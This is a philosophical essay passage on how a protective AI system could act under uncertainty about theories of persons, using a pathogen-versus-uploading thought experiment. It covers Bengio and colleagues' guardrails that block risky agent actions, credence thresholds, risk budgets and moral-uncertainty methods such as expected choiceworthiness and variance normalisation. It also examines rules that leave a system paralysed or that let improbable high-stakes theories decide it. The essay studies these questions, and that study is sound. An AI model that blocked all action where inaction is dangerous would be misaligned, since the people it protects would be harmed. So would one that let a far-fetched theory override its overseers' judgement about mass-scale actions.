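*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest formal analogue of the every-ontology rule. It considers a guardrail, a program that blocks another system's actions if they seem too likely to cause harm. Even when the true theory of the world is unknown, the true probability of harm can't exceed the highest estimate from a group of theories that includes the true one. The guardrail can therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

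The guardrail ranks theories by credence and counts a theory as plausible if its credence is at least a fraction *α* of the combined credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in Greaves's definition.) Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is smaller than *δ* times the initial credence in the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory always stays in the plausible group. In that case, the highest risk estimate in the group is never below the true risk.

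Suppose that animalism is true, that the system starts with 15% credence in it, and that the designers want a 95% guarantee. Then *α* must be below 0.75%, which is low enough to include the field theory, which has 2% credence. If the system started with only 1% credence in the true theory, *α* would have to be below 0.05%. *α* must be this low because misleading evidence might temporarily reduce the credence in the true theory. If no evidence can ever affect the choice between theories of persons, *α* could safely be 10%, which would keep animalism and exclude the field theory, but the system would then depend entirely on its starting credences.

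The 2024 paper also tests the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine. An agent chooses among ten options whose rewards it has to learn, and the machine explodes if a reward is too high. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with *α* near 0 blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With *α* near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate settings, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Using the most cautious theory had no clear advantage over averaging in this small experiment, although the averaging guardrail has no comparable theorem to support it.

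### From rival hypotheses to rival ontologies

These results cover rival hypotheses but not yet rival ontologies. Cohen and Hutter's models all use the same actions, observations and rewards, and differ in which observations and rewards they predict will follow an action. The functional and biological views can lead to the same predictions, so an agent that relied on rewards from grateful uploaded people would expect the same rewards on either view.

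Bengio and colleagues' framework is easier to adapt, because it lets two theories predict the same observations but give different probabilities of harm. In their example, "harm" means harm that has occurred in one theory and harm that someone has recorded in the other. As long as the records are accurate, the ratio of the credences in the two theories stays the same. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories under consideration, so it can block tampering with the records. The functional and biological views could be related in the same way, except that no observation may ever distinguish them. The system's initial credences would then need a philosophical justification, since experience could not correct them.

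Every ontology also needs its own definition of catastrophe before the rule can be applied. Bengio and colleagues (2024) assume that somebody has already specified what harm is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail that considers the plausible interpretations of a safety instruction and can point to the safest option if some of them suggest harm. These interpretations could include different readings of "humanity". But in a 2026 successor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues still leave the choice of harmful event to the designers and call it a very difficult normative question.

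An example from Sauchelli shows why an ontology does not supply this definition by itself. On the version of animalism used so far, each of us ends at death, but on a second version we are essentially organisms, living or not, so a corpse may still be one of us. If the designers define extinction as the point at which none of us exists, then on the second version the pathogen could kill everyone without causing extinction, as long as the bodies lasted. The risk of extinction from waiting would be close to zero, so waiting would be acceptable under this ontology. To avoid that result, the designers would have to add a requirement that people be alive, which is a judgement about what matters and doesn't follow from the theory of what we are.

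Defenders can reply that several local definitions are easier to write than a universal one. An animalist can define catastrophe in terms of organisms and a functionalist in terms of minds, and neither has to translate the other's terms. The system only has to identify the same action in each ontology, and human-scale descriptions such as "move everyone into the shelters" are usually enough.

Requiring that an action be acceptable under every ontology gives a great deal of power to whoever writes each ontology's definition of catastrophe. If one definition is too broad, the rule will forbid harmless actions even if every other ontology allows them. A definition that is too narrow may leave out the risks that most worry people who hold that ontology. Somebody has to compare the definitions and judge whether they are reasonable, which requires a general idea of catastrophe that doesn't belong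 to any one ontology.

### When nothing is allowed

With a limit of 5%, the rule forbids all three responses to the pathogen, including waiting. But the system can't avoid choosing one, because doing nothing means waiting.

The designers could add a fallback that, when no action passes, selects the one whose highest risk across the candidate ontologies is lowest. This is the maximin rule again, and it would select sheltering. It fails when more far-fetched ontologies are added. If the candidates also included a theory on which waiting was certain to be fatal, every response would have a highest risk of 100%, and the fallback would rank them all equally.

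Another remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guardrail does this by withholding an answer if releasing it would increase the odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer. It uses a single probability that averages over interpretations, but the designers could make the same comparison separately within each ontology. The rule would then allow an action only if it doesn't increase the risk by more than a set margin under any ontology above the floor. Doing nothing always passes, because it can't be riskier than itself. Sheltering also passes under the original three theories, since it lowers the risk from 10% to 6% under each.

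This version always leaves the system a permitted response, but it assumes that withholding is the conservative option. The 2026 paper acknowledges this assumption and the need for a different analysis where abstaining carries risks of its own. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, similarly studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting. The agent learns only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic. Abstaining is a good precaution for a surgical robot before it makes an incision, but less so halfway through an operation.

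A protective system faced with a pathogen is in the second position. If the field theory were added, the comparative rule would allow only waiting, and the system would accept a 10% risk of extinction despite having 98% credence in theories on which sheltering would reduce that risk to 6%. Over ten such outbreaks, humanity would have about a 35% chance of survival if the system always waited and about a 54% chance if it always sheltered people.

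The system could also leave the decision to people, as Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor. This works well if the mentor has information that the agent lacks. A doctor may know whether the shelters have enough air, but nobody knows whether uploading preserves a person. The disease would also keep spreading while people debated, so consulting them would amount to waiting. The designers could reduce this delay by asking the questions before any outbreak, although people might answer differently once they were in danger.

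A defender of the rule may accept some paralysis to avoid irreversible mistakes, which is reasonable when inaction is safe. If no pathogen threatened anyone and someone proposed uploading humanity to make life more comfortable, the rule would forbid it, and people would lose little by staying as they were. The paralysis becomes too harmful to accept when inaction is also dangerous, which is often when people most need a protective system.

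### The floor and the limit

Raising the credence floor would remove the field theory, but it could also remove serious theories. Among the original three theories, a floor of 30% leaves only the functional view. The rule would then allow uploading everyone, even though the system has 40% credence in theories on which this would cause extinction.

The result also depends on how the designers count ontologies. Sauchelli notes that psychological theories of what we are can differ in which mental states matter, how much continuity they require, how the states have to be organised and what has to connect them. Animalism has at least the two versions described above. Suppose the designers divide the biological view into five versions and animalism into three, each with a credence of 5%. If the floor is also 5%, none of the eight is above it, and the rule allows uploading even though the designers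 think it is just as likely to be fatal as before.

Cohen and Hutter's way of selecting models is better in this respect. If the system considers theories from most to least probable until they total more than 95% of its credence, it can't stop after the functional view, which has only 60%. It must include some of the others, however finely the designers divide them. The same threshold excludes the field theory, because the three original theories together have 98%. But if many far-fetched theories together had more than 5%, the system would have to include at least one of them.

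The designers could also use Birch's test and admit only ontologies that are realistic possibilities on the evidence. The test would exclude the field theory but would be hard to apply to animalism. Philosophers support animalism mainly by argument, and experiments may never show whether a person is an organism or a mind. A panel would have to decide which arguments were good enough, and any theory it rejected would have no influence on the system, even if the theory later turned out to be right.

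Another problem with the limit is that risks accumulate. An action with a 6% risk passes a limit of 8%, but ten such actions carry a total risk of about 46%. Bengio and colleagues (2026) point out that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to an unacceptable risk. For a system that operates for a limited period, they suggest dividing a total risk budget among its decisions. With a budget of 8% for ten equally risky decisions, each could carry a risk of only about 0.8%, and the system could not use the shelters even once. Over the lifetime of a protective goal, any fixed budget would leave almost nothing for each decision.

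### Ontologies nobody has thought of

We can test an action only against ontologies that somebody has proposed. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the time as well as their own did. His examples include nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking such alternatives too. If the same is true of theories of persons, an action could be acceptable under every known ontology and still be a catastrophe under the true one.

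The theorems don't protect against this, because they all assume that the true theory is among those the system started with. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption safer by including every model that a computer could in principle simulate, even theories that no human has thought of. But these models only predict observations and rewards. An unconceived theory of persons might predict exactly the same observations as the biological view but differ from it on who survives, so adding more predictive models would not supply the missing definition of catastrophe.

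A system could reserve some credence for an ontology nobody has thought of. But the rule needs a specific probability of catastrophe for each action under that ontology, and there is no way to work one out from a theory that hasn't been conceived. If the system assumes the worst, the rule forbids every action. If it assumes the average risk under the known theories, adding the unknown ontology changes nothing.

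Designers could instead treat novelty as a warning sign, as Ebtekar and Cohen do. People have lived in sealed spaces such as submarines for months without harm, which is some evidence that shelters are safe even if nobody has the correct theory of consciousness. If shelters were fatal under some unknown ontology, there would have to be a reason why submarines are not. Nobody has comparable experience of life as a computer program.

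In Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, this protection weakens each time an event is repeated. Suppose a few thousand volunteers had themselves uploaded and their copies reported that all was well. Uploading everyone would still be unprecedented, but uploading one more person would not. The agent would then have less reason to leave the next case to its mentor, even though it had learned nothing about whether the volunteers survived.

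## Weighing ontologies as one weighs moral theories

The every-ontology rule ignores how probable a theory is once it is above the credence floor. A protective system could instead weight each theory of persons by its credence, as people do with uncertain facts. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers how likely it is to rain and how much she would mind getting wet.

The standard method for uncertain facts is to maximise expected utility. If action *x* leads to outcome *s* with probability *p*(*s*|*x*), its expected utility is

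EU(*x*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*|*x*) *U*(*s*).

The formula has only one utility function, *U*, so using it means assuming that the chooser knows how good each outcome would be and is unsure only about which will happen. Supporters of rival ontologies can disagree about both. The dispute between the functional and biological views is largely about facts, and designers who cared only about conscious lives could handle it with a single *U*. But an animalist and a functionalist might agree on all those facts, including that the copies feel joy and grief, and still disagree about whether humanity had survived. Each ontology *Oᵢ* then needs its own value function, and the formula doesn't show how to combine them.

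Philosophers have studied the same problem in ethics, where they call it moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that people should treat uncertainty about right and wrong much as they treat uncertainty about facts. In one example, Sophie thinks it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she lacks information about what chickens experience or is unsure which experiences make something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide what to eat. The philosopher Zanetti objects that someone torn between moral theories must know what those theories are, and so should be able to tell how much of her uncertainty is moral. Someone unsure about uploading seems less likely to be able to tell, because doubts about what a copy feels are hard to separate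 from doubts about what survival is.

A theory of persons, if true, may be true necessarily, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that claims of this kind can still have a probability between 0 and 1. Their example is the 1,000th digit of π. Whether it is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, but for someone who hasn't worked it out, a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7 is worth about 10 cents.

### Expected choiceworthiness

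The choiceworthiness of an option according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, at least when the theories' values are comparable. This is the average across theories, weighted by credence:

EC(*x*) = Σᵢ *cᵢ* CW*ᵢ*(*x*).

In the pathogen example, let an option's choiceworthiness be humanity's probability of survival. Waiting then scores 0.90 on all three theories and sheltering scores 0.94. Uploading everyone scores 0.99 on the functional view and 0 on the other two. With 60% credence in the functional view, the expected choiceworthiness of uploading is about 0.59, so the system chooses the shelters. It would upload people only if its credence in the functional view exceeded 0.94/0.99, or about 95%. The threshold is high because, compared with sheltering,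 uploading raises the chance of survival by only 5 percentage points if the functional view is true and lowers it from 94% to 0 if the view is false.

Nicholas Agar made a similar argument about individuals in *Humanity's End* (2010). John Searle had argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Agar concluded that uploading would be irrational as long as Searle might be right, because people who kept their biological brains would have other ways to live long and well. Neil Levy replied in 2011 that so many actions might cause death that a principle of avoiding them all gives no guidance. Calculating expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem because it accounts for the probability of death and the alternatives. If there were no shelters and the pathogen would certainly kill everyone with a living body, uploading would be the best option at any credence above zero that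 uploads would have minds.

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), Jeff Sebo applies the same kind of averaging to consciousness. He considers the principle that we should multiply the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were sentient. A copy with a 60% chance of being conscious would then count for 60% as much as one that was certainly conscious. This 60% is a credence, unlike the 0.503 that de Blanc's method produced.

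### Acting on the favourite theory

A simpler method is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence, as the philosopher Edward Gracely suggested in 1996. If *Oₖ* is that theory, the system chooses the option with the highest CW*ₖ*(*x*). With 60% credence in the functional view, it uploads everyone. The system never has to compare one theory's values with another's, but it also ignores how much would be lost if *Oₖ* were false.

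Like the credence floor, the method gives results that depend on how people count theories. Suppose the system has 40% credence in the functional view, 35% in the biological view and 25% in animalism. It uploads everyone, although 60% of its credence is in theories on which uploading causes extinction. MacAskill and colleagues show that redescribing the theories can reverse the choice. In their example, Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival view, so she follows utilitarianism. Then she learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The rival view is now her favourite, although she has not become any more confident in it.

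The same thing could happen with the original credences in the pathogen example. If the designers split the functional view into three versions that differ in how much detail a copy must reproduce, each would have a credence of 20%. The biological view, with 25%, would become the favourite, and the system would choose the shelters.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the method, propose counting two theories as one if the chooser is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different actions. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in the view that benefits to the worst off matter more. She is unsure how much more they matter, so she divides the 98% equally among 98 versions of that view, which differ only in rare situations. Each version gets 1%, which makes utilitarianism her favourite theory. A protective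 system would be even more exposed to this problem, since over millions of years it might meet nearly every situation in which two versions of a theory differ.

Choosing the option most likely to be right would avoid the counting problem. With credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, the system would choose the shelters no matter how finely the designers divided the theories. But with 60% credence in the functional view, it would upload everyone, accepting a 40% chance of certain extinction to gain 5 percentage points.

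MacAskill and colleagues also describe a case in which the sensible option is not the best on any theory. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the woman the whole dose produces 50 units of welfare, giving it to the chimpanzee produces 100, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the dose has an expected choiceworthiness of 73.5, compared with 50 for either alternative. But splitting is slightly wrong on both views, so a doctor who followed her favourite theory, or chose the option most likely to be right, would never do it.

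### Variance normalisation

When theories have no common scale of value, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling each one so that its scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. The rescaled score is

*Nᵢ*(*x*) = (CW*ᵢ*(*x*) − *μᵢ*)/*σᵢ*,

where *μᵢ* is the mean of theory *i*'s scores over the available options and *σᵢ* is their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The system then averages these scores by credence as before.

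| Response | Rescaled score on the functional view | Rescaled score on the biological view or animalism | Average with 60% credence in the functional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1.18 | 0.66 | −0.44 |
| Shelter | −0.09 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Upload everyone | 1.27 | −1.41 | 0.20 |

Sheltering wins narrowly, and the system would switch to uploading at a credence of about 61% in the functional view. The threshold is much lower than 95% because rescaling magnifies small differences. It reduces the gap between sheltering and uploading on the biological view from about 19 times the gap on the functional view to about 1.6 times.

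Equalising the variance of theories' scores is meant to give equally probable theories an "equal say". A theory that scores every option equally is indifferent between them and has no effect on the choice. With *n* options, one can represent any theory as a point in *n*-dimensional space, with its scores as coordinates. The distance from that point to the nearest indifferent theory is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so theories with equal variance are equally far from having no influence.

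MacAskill and colleagues prefer this to Ted Lockhart's earlier proposal, which gives every theory the same best score and the same worst score. Lockhart's method gives too much influence to theories that divide all actions into the permitted and the forbidden. If someone has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst case is 10 billion people living in agony, applying the method to all possible decisions gives any lie the same score under the ban as that worst case gets under utilitarianism. The method would then rule out lying to a murderer to save one's family.

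### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament in 2009, in which imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to its credence and can bargain before they vote. In the pathogen example, 60 of 100 delegates would represent the functional view, 25 the biological view and 15 animalism. If the delegates expected the majority to win every vote, the 60 would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins.

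Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later modelled such bargaining in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using the economist John Nash's theory. Let *dᵢ* be the value that theory *i*'s delegates expect if the talks fail. Among the agreements that leave nobody worse off than failure would, the delegates choose the one with the highest value of

Πᵢ (CW*ᵢ*(*x*) − *dᵢ*)^*cᵢ*,

a product in which each theory's gain has its credence as an exponent.

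Suppose that if the talks fail, a lottery gives uploading a 60% chance and sheltering a 40% chance. To the functional view's delegates, the lottery is worth 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.97, so they would lose 0.03 by agreeing to shelter. To the other delegates, it is worth only 0.4 × 0.94, or about 0.38, so they would gain about 0.56 from the same agreement. They can't agree on any mix of the three original responses, because making uploading more likely helps one side and harms the other. But the other delegates could gain a lot by making a small concession. The system could move everyone into shelters and also store a scan of every brain, to be run as a copy if the pathogen got in. If the scans raised the chance of survival on the functional view to 0.98, every delegate would prefer this plan to the lottery.

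A system that maximised expected choiceworthiness would also choose this plan if someone added it to the list. The parliament gives designers a reason to look for such compromises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that improbable theories with enormous stakes dominated bargaining less easily, but they tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was the better method overall.

### Whether the theories share a scale

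Using survival probability as the score assumes that survival is worth the same on every theory, and there may be no fact about whether it is. The scale of a theory's scores may be arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the functional view's scores by ten would then leave the view itself unchanged. But if the designers did this and left the other theories' scores alone, the credence needed for expected choiceworthiness to favour uploading would fall from 95% to about 65%. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Scale Problem. It can arise even between theories that agree about what kind of thing is valuable. If they disagree about that too, it is unclear what a common unit would measure.

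One remedy is to match the theories at a point where they agree. Everyone thinks it would be terrible if the pathogen killed all of humanity, so the designers could set that loss at 1 on every theory. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli accepts an objection from Ord and Brian Hedden to his own earlier proposal to compare theories through the rankings they share. The objection is that two theories can rank the same outcomes in the same order, and even agree about how the gaps between those outcomes compare, while still differing on the size of the gaps.

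Matching theories in this way can also produce contradictions, as MacAskill and colleagues show with a drug that would give two people nine more years each. Suppose a utilitarian counts years lived, while someone who gives priority to the worse off counts the square root of that number. Both think that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. If the patients are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on the priority view. If they are 64, saving one is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on the priority view. One unit of priority-weighted value therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if the theories are matched on the young patients, but about 17 if they are matched on the old ones.

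Theories of persons are easier to compare if they disagree only about what uploading is. Their supporters could then share a scale on which survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, and differ only over where uploading belongs on it. The comparison becomes doubtful when a theory includes its own account of value. A functionalist may think that computer minds could have far better lives than ours, and an animalist may value the life of the organism in a way that functionalists don't recognise.

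Makins proposes asking people how much they would want each option if a given theory were true. The system would then maximise the average strength of these desires:

ED(*x*) = Σᵢ *cᵢ* *d*(*x*|*Oᵢ*),

where *d*(*x*|*Oᵢ*) is how much a person would want *x* on the supposition that *Oᵢ* is true. Since all the numbers measure one person's desires, they share a scale. The method even works for theories that contain only rules, such as the Ten Commandments, because someone can imagine that lying is forbidden and consider how much she would then want to avoid it. The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that desires under different suppositions are comparable. Makins replies that people have no trouble comparing beliefs in this way, for example by asking whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

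This would help the designers more if the protective goal concerned only one person. But they would have to combine the desires of many people, and people not yet born could not take part. Makins's account also allows someone to care less about a theory's demands than the theory requires. That is realistic for an individual, but a system using this method might neglect distant generations because the people it consulted did.

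If no common scale exists, the designers have to choose a way of rescaling, and the choice affects the result. Lockhart's method, applied to the three responses, favours uploading once credence in the functional view exceeds about 64%. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule from voting theory. It scores an option on each theory by the number of options below it minus the number above it, then averages the scores, weighted by credence. Here it favours uploading above about 67%. Zanetti suggests choosing an option that does well enough under several methods of rescaling. At 60% credence in the functional view, variance normalisation, Lockhart's method and the Borda rule all favour the shelters. At 65%, the first two favour uploading but the Borda rule does not, so the system would need some further reason to choose.

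### Domination by high stakes

Suppose that, on the functional view, an uploaded future would be worth 1,000 times as much as a biological one, perhaps because computer minds could live much longer and in much greater numbers. Uploading everyone then scores 990 on that view, and its expected choiceworthiness exceeds the 0.94 of sheltering once credence in the functional view passes 0.94/990, or about 0.1%. A system that maximizes expected choiceworthiness would therefore upload everyone even if it were 99.8% sure that this would kill them.

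This result depends partly on the assumption that the chance to upload will never return. People in the shelters might later discover whether the functional view was true, and upload themselves only if it was. On the functional view, sheltering would then be worth about 940, so uploading immediately would gain only 50. Uploading immediately would still have the higher expected choiceworthiness at any credence in the functional view above about 2%.

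Zanetti describes a person who has 49.5% credence in each of two theories on which option C is worth 100 and option A is worth nothing, and 1% credence in a third theory, on which A is worth 9,999. The expected choiceworthiness of A is 99.99 and that of C is 99, so she should choose A even though 99% of her credence is in theories that favor C. The agent that could conceive only of classical atoms went wrong in a similar way, by acting for the sake of an outer universe that nobody else would have believed in.

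Defenders can reply that small probabilities of great harm often should guide action. As Makins notes, people wear seatbelts although they don't expect to crash. Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity and a million-dollar device that could deflect it. Obviously we should build the device, although we would almost certainly be wasting the money. But in the asteroid case, everyone agrees about how bad extinction would be. In the upload case, the factor of 1,000 comes from the same theory that the system thinks is probably false, and another improbable theory could imply a factor of a million.

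Rescaling prevents this kind of domination. Under variance normalisation, multiplying the value of an uploaded future by 1,000 lowers the threshold only from 61% to about 51%.

| Method | Choice with 60% credence in the functional view | Credence at which the system switches to uploading | The same, if an uploaded future is worth 1,000 times more on the functional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shelter | About 95% | About 0.1% |
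| Favourite theory | Upload | When no other theory has as much credence | No change |
| Variance normalisation | Shelter | About 61% | About 51% |
| Parliament, if no bargain is possible | Upload | 50% | No change |

The drawback is that the system also ignores real differences in stakes. If an uploaded future would be 1,000 times better on a scale that everyone accepted, that should matter a great deal. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reserve variance normalisation for theories that can't be compared and use expected choiceworthiness where they can. The designers would have to decide whether the views can be compared before they could choose a method, and at 30% credence in the functional view, that decision alone would determine whether the system uploaded everyone.

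### Where the credences come from

Few people object to assigning a 1-in-1,000 chance to an asteroid strike, but 60% credence in the functional view can look arbitrary. Sepielli prefers to treat such numbers as epistemic probabilities, which people state when they express their uncertainty instead of reporting it. Someone who says that Elizabeth Warren will probably win an election is talking about the election, and may be mistaken, even though the remark also shows how confident the speaker is. The number can't be a frequency, because there is no series of cases in which the theory is sometimes true and sometimes false. Treating it as a report of someone's confidence would make the right action depend on that person's psychology, and a Nazi's confidence in his own moral views would not excuse what he did.

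Arguments can raise or lower these probabilities without settling the matter. In Sepielli's example, pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley. If intending a death turned out to be no worse than foreseeing one, pushing the man would be more likely to be right, but there might be another reason against it. Similarly, refuting Searle's argument against thinking machines would make the functional view more probable but not certain.

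Nobody can defend an exact credence in the functional view, but that doesn't always matter. If the designers maximise expected choiceworthiness and survival is worth the same on every theory, the system chooses the shelters at any credence from 0 to 94%, so they need only agree that they are not almost certain of the functional view. With variance normalisation, the difference between 60% and 62% determines whether the system uploads everyone, and no argument about consciousness could justify such precision.

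Very high credences deserve suspicion too. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Designers who were 98% sure of the functional view would exceed the 95% threshold for uploading, but if they were only as reliable as those subjects, their credence should be far below it.

### Sensitivity to the list of options

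Another weakness of variance normalisation is that options nobody would choose affect the result. Waiting is worse than sheltering on all three theories. But if the designers remove waiting from the list, sheltering and uploading are the same distance apart on every theory, and the system uploads people at any credence in the functional view above 50%. At 60% credence, it would therefore choose the shelters if waiting was on the list and upload everyone if it wasn't.

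Adding a terrible option has the opposite effect. Suppose the system could also release more of the pathogen, which would certainly kill everyone, whichever theory is true. This option widens the range of scores on the functional view, so the small gap between sheltering and uploading shrinks when the designers rescale the scores. The threshold for uploading rises from 61% to about 94%.

Even the way the designers describe an option can change the threshold. If they list the equally safe eastern and western shelters as separate options, the threshold falls to just under 60%, low enough that the system uploads everyone. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a "measure", its share of the space of possibilities. If sheltering has a measure of one third, the eastern and western shelters have one sixth each, and the threshold returns to 61%.

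A measure doesn't help with waiting or releasing the pathogen, because these are separate actions, not duplicates. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account can lead to intransitive choices across situations, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The designers could calculate the mean and variance over every decision the system might face, so that adding one option made little difference, but someone would then have to assign a measure to all those possible decisions. Expected choiceworthiness avoids these difficulties because it compares sheltering with uploading in the same way whatever the other options are.

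### Whether such uncertainty should guide action

Some philosophers deny that people should hedge between moral theories. Elizabeth Harman argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) that what someone ought to do depends on which moral view is true, and that a sincere mistake is no excuse. She thinks a person who believes that a wrong action is required already cares too little about what makes it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone excuses no one. But Susan has considered all the evidence and arguments available to her and still doesn't know how much the chimpanzee's welfare matters. They think it is reckless of her to risk a grave wrong when she could split the dose.

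Brian Weatherson, with support from Hedden, argues that hedging requires a bad motive, because someone who hedges wants to do the right thing, whatever that is, when she should care directly about the people her action affects. Sepielli replies in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation* (2016) that a medical board can be unsure how to balance a patient's autonomy against her well-being while caring about both. Designers can likewise care about people's bodies, memories and experiences without knowing which of these survival requires.

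Weatherson also argues that if people should hedge about morality, they should also hedge about what is good for them, but that they need not. In his example, Bob walks home past an art gallery because he knows he won't enjoy the beautiful pictures. Bob thinks there is a small chance that appreciating beauty is good for him anyway, but walking on does not seem to be a mistake. MacAskill and colleagues answer with Charlie, who is fairly sure that only pleasure matters and can enter an experience machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant. He would lose real friendships and achievements, which he thinks might matter too. Entering seems too risky for him even if only pleasure does in fact matter.

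Hedging could also start a regress. Designers who are unsure about theories of persons may also be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or normalise variance, and then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody can be uncertain at infinitely many levels, so people can act on the first level at which they have no doubts. They add that anyone who believes in rational choice faces the same regress, because people can also doubt the rules for choosing under ordinary uncertainty.

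Harman's objection applies to disagreements about whether conscious uploaded copies would count as humanity's survival, but not to disagreements about whether a copy feels anything. A 40% chance that a copy feels nothing is uncertainty about a fact, which even critics of moral hedging can take into account. On the question of survival, her view implies that the system should act on the true answer, whatever anyone's credences are. But designers who don't know the true answer can't give the system that instruction in a form it could follow. If they gave it their best guess instead, they would be using the favourite-theory method.

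## Whether human concepts survive in better theories

A protective system that weighs theories needs a list of them, and over millions of years it would keep adding to that list. Translating the goal into each new theory, or stating it in human-scale terms, is meant to make the goal outlast any particular list, but both approaches depend on what the new theories contain. De Blanc's map is useful only if the new ontology has something close to what the old goal was about, and the sample criterion in everyday terms works only if someone can still tell who is alive and free. Scientists have replaced their ontologies before, so history provides some evidence about which concepts last.

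### Temperature, simultaneity, caloric and vital force

In the nineteenth century, physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. They found that the temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Nearly everything people had said about hot and cold things was still true. The new theory also showed where the concept of temperature stops applying, since a single molecule has no temperature.

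Simultaneity survived less completely. According to special relativity, two events that happen at the same time for one observer can happen at different times for another observer moving relative to the first. On Earth, the difference is too small to notice: a passenger on a fast train and someone on the platform would disagree by about a billionth of a second about events 1,000 kilometres apart along the track. But if people settled both sides of the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years across, travellers crossing it at a tenth of the speed of light could disagree with people at home by about 10,000 years about which generation on the far side was alive "now". A goal that counted the people alive at one moment would therefore need an extra rule for choosing the moment, but a goal of preventing human extinction would not, because all observers agree about whether humanity eventually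 dies out.

The concept of caloric, a fluid that heat was supposed to consist of, did not survive. A fluid stored in metal should run out, but friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. Many physiologists once believed that a vital force distinguished living bodies from other matter, but biologists gave up this idea as they found chemical explanations for digestion, breathing and heredity. Doctors continued to distinguish living patients from dead ones, so the concept "alive" outlasted a theory of what life is.

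The AI researcher Richard Ngo sorts changes in theory in *Science-informed normativity* (2022). Some replace old concepts, as when spirits and curses gave way to phlogiston and miasmas (the bad air once blamed for disease), and these gave way to oxidation and bacteria. Others keep the old concepts as approximations, as with absolute space and time. Still others, such as the discovery of dark matter, only add something new. "Alive" looks more like temperature than like caloric (the fluid once thought to be heat), because people apply it to things they can observe and did not invent it to explain them. But "witch" was an everyday word too, and few people now think it applied to anyone in the sense its users intended.

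The features we associate with being "alive" have also separated once already, without any change in physics. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity all stopped within minutes of each other. Ventilators then kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat these patients as dead. The old concept still applied clearly to almost everyone, but not to these patients. Uploading would separate more of the features that have always gone together.

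### Laudan's argument and the structural realist's reply

Scientific realists hold that a theory's success is evidence that the things it describes exist. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that succeeded in their day even though their central terms refer to nothing, including theories of caloric, phlogiston, vital forces and the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Laplace, for example, used caloric to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which was too low. If successful theories have so often been wrong about what exists, the success of today's theories is weak evidence that the things they describe exist.

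The same argument could apply to people's everyday understanding of each other. Paul Churchland argued, also in 1981, that "belief" and "desire" belong to an ancient theory of human behaviour, which neuroscience may replace entirely. If it did, a definition of a person as whatever remembers and plans would refer to nothing. Few philosophers have adopted so extreme a view. Laudan's critics also point out that a list of failures can't show how often successful concepts fail, because it leaves out those that survived.

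In 1989, John Worrall defended a compromise known as structural realism, which holds that science tends to keep a theory's mathematical structure while changing its account of what has that structure. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects at each angle, treating light as a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but Fresnel's equations follow from the electromagnetic theory that replaced his. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the temperatures between which a heat engine runs limit its efficiency. He thought heat was a fluid called caloric, but engineers still use the limit.

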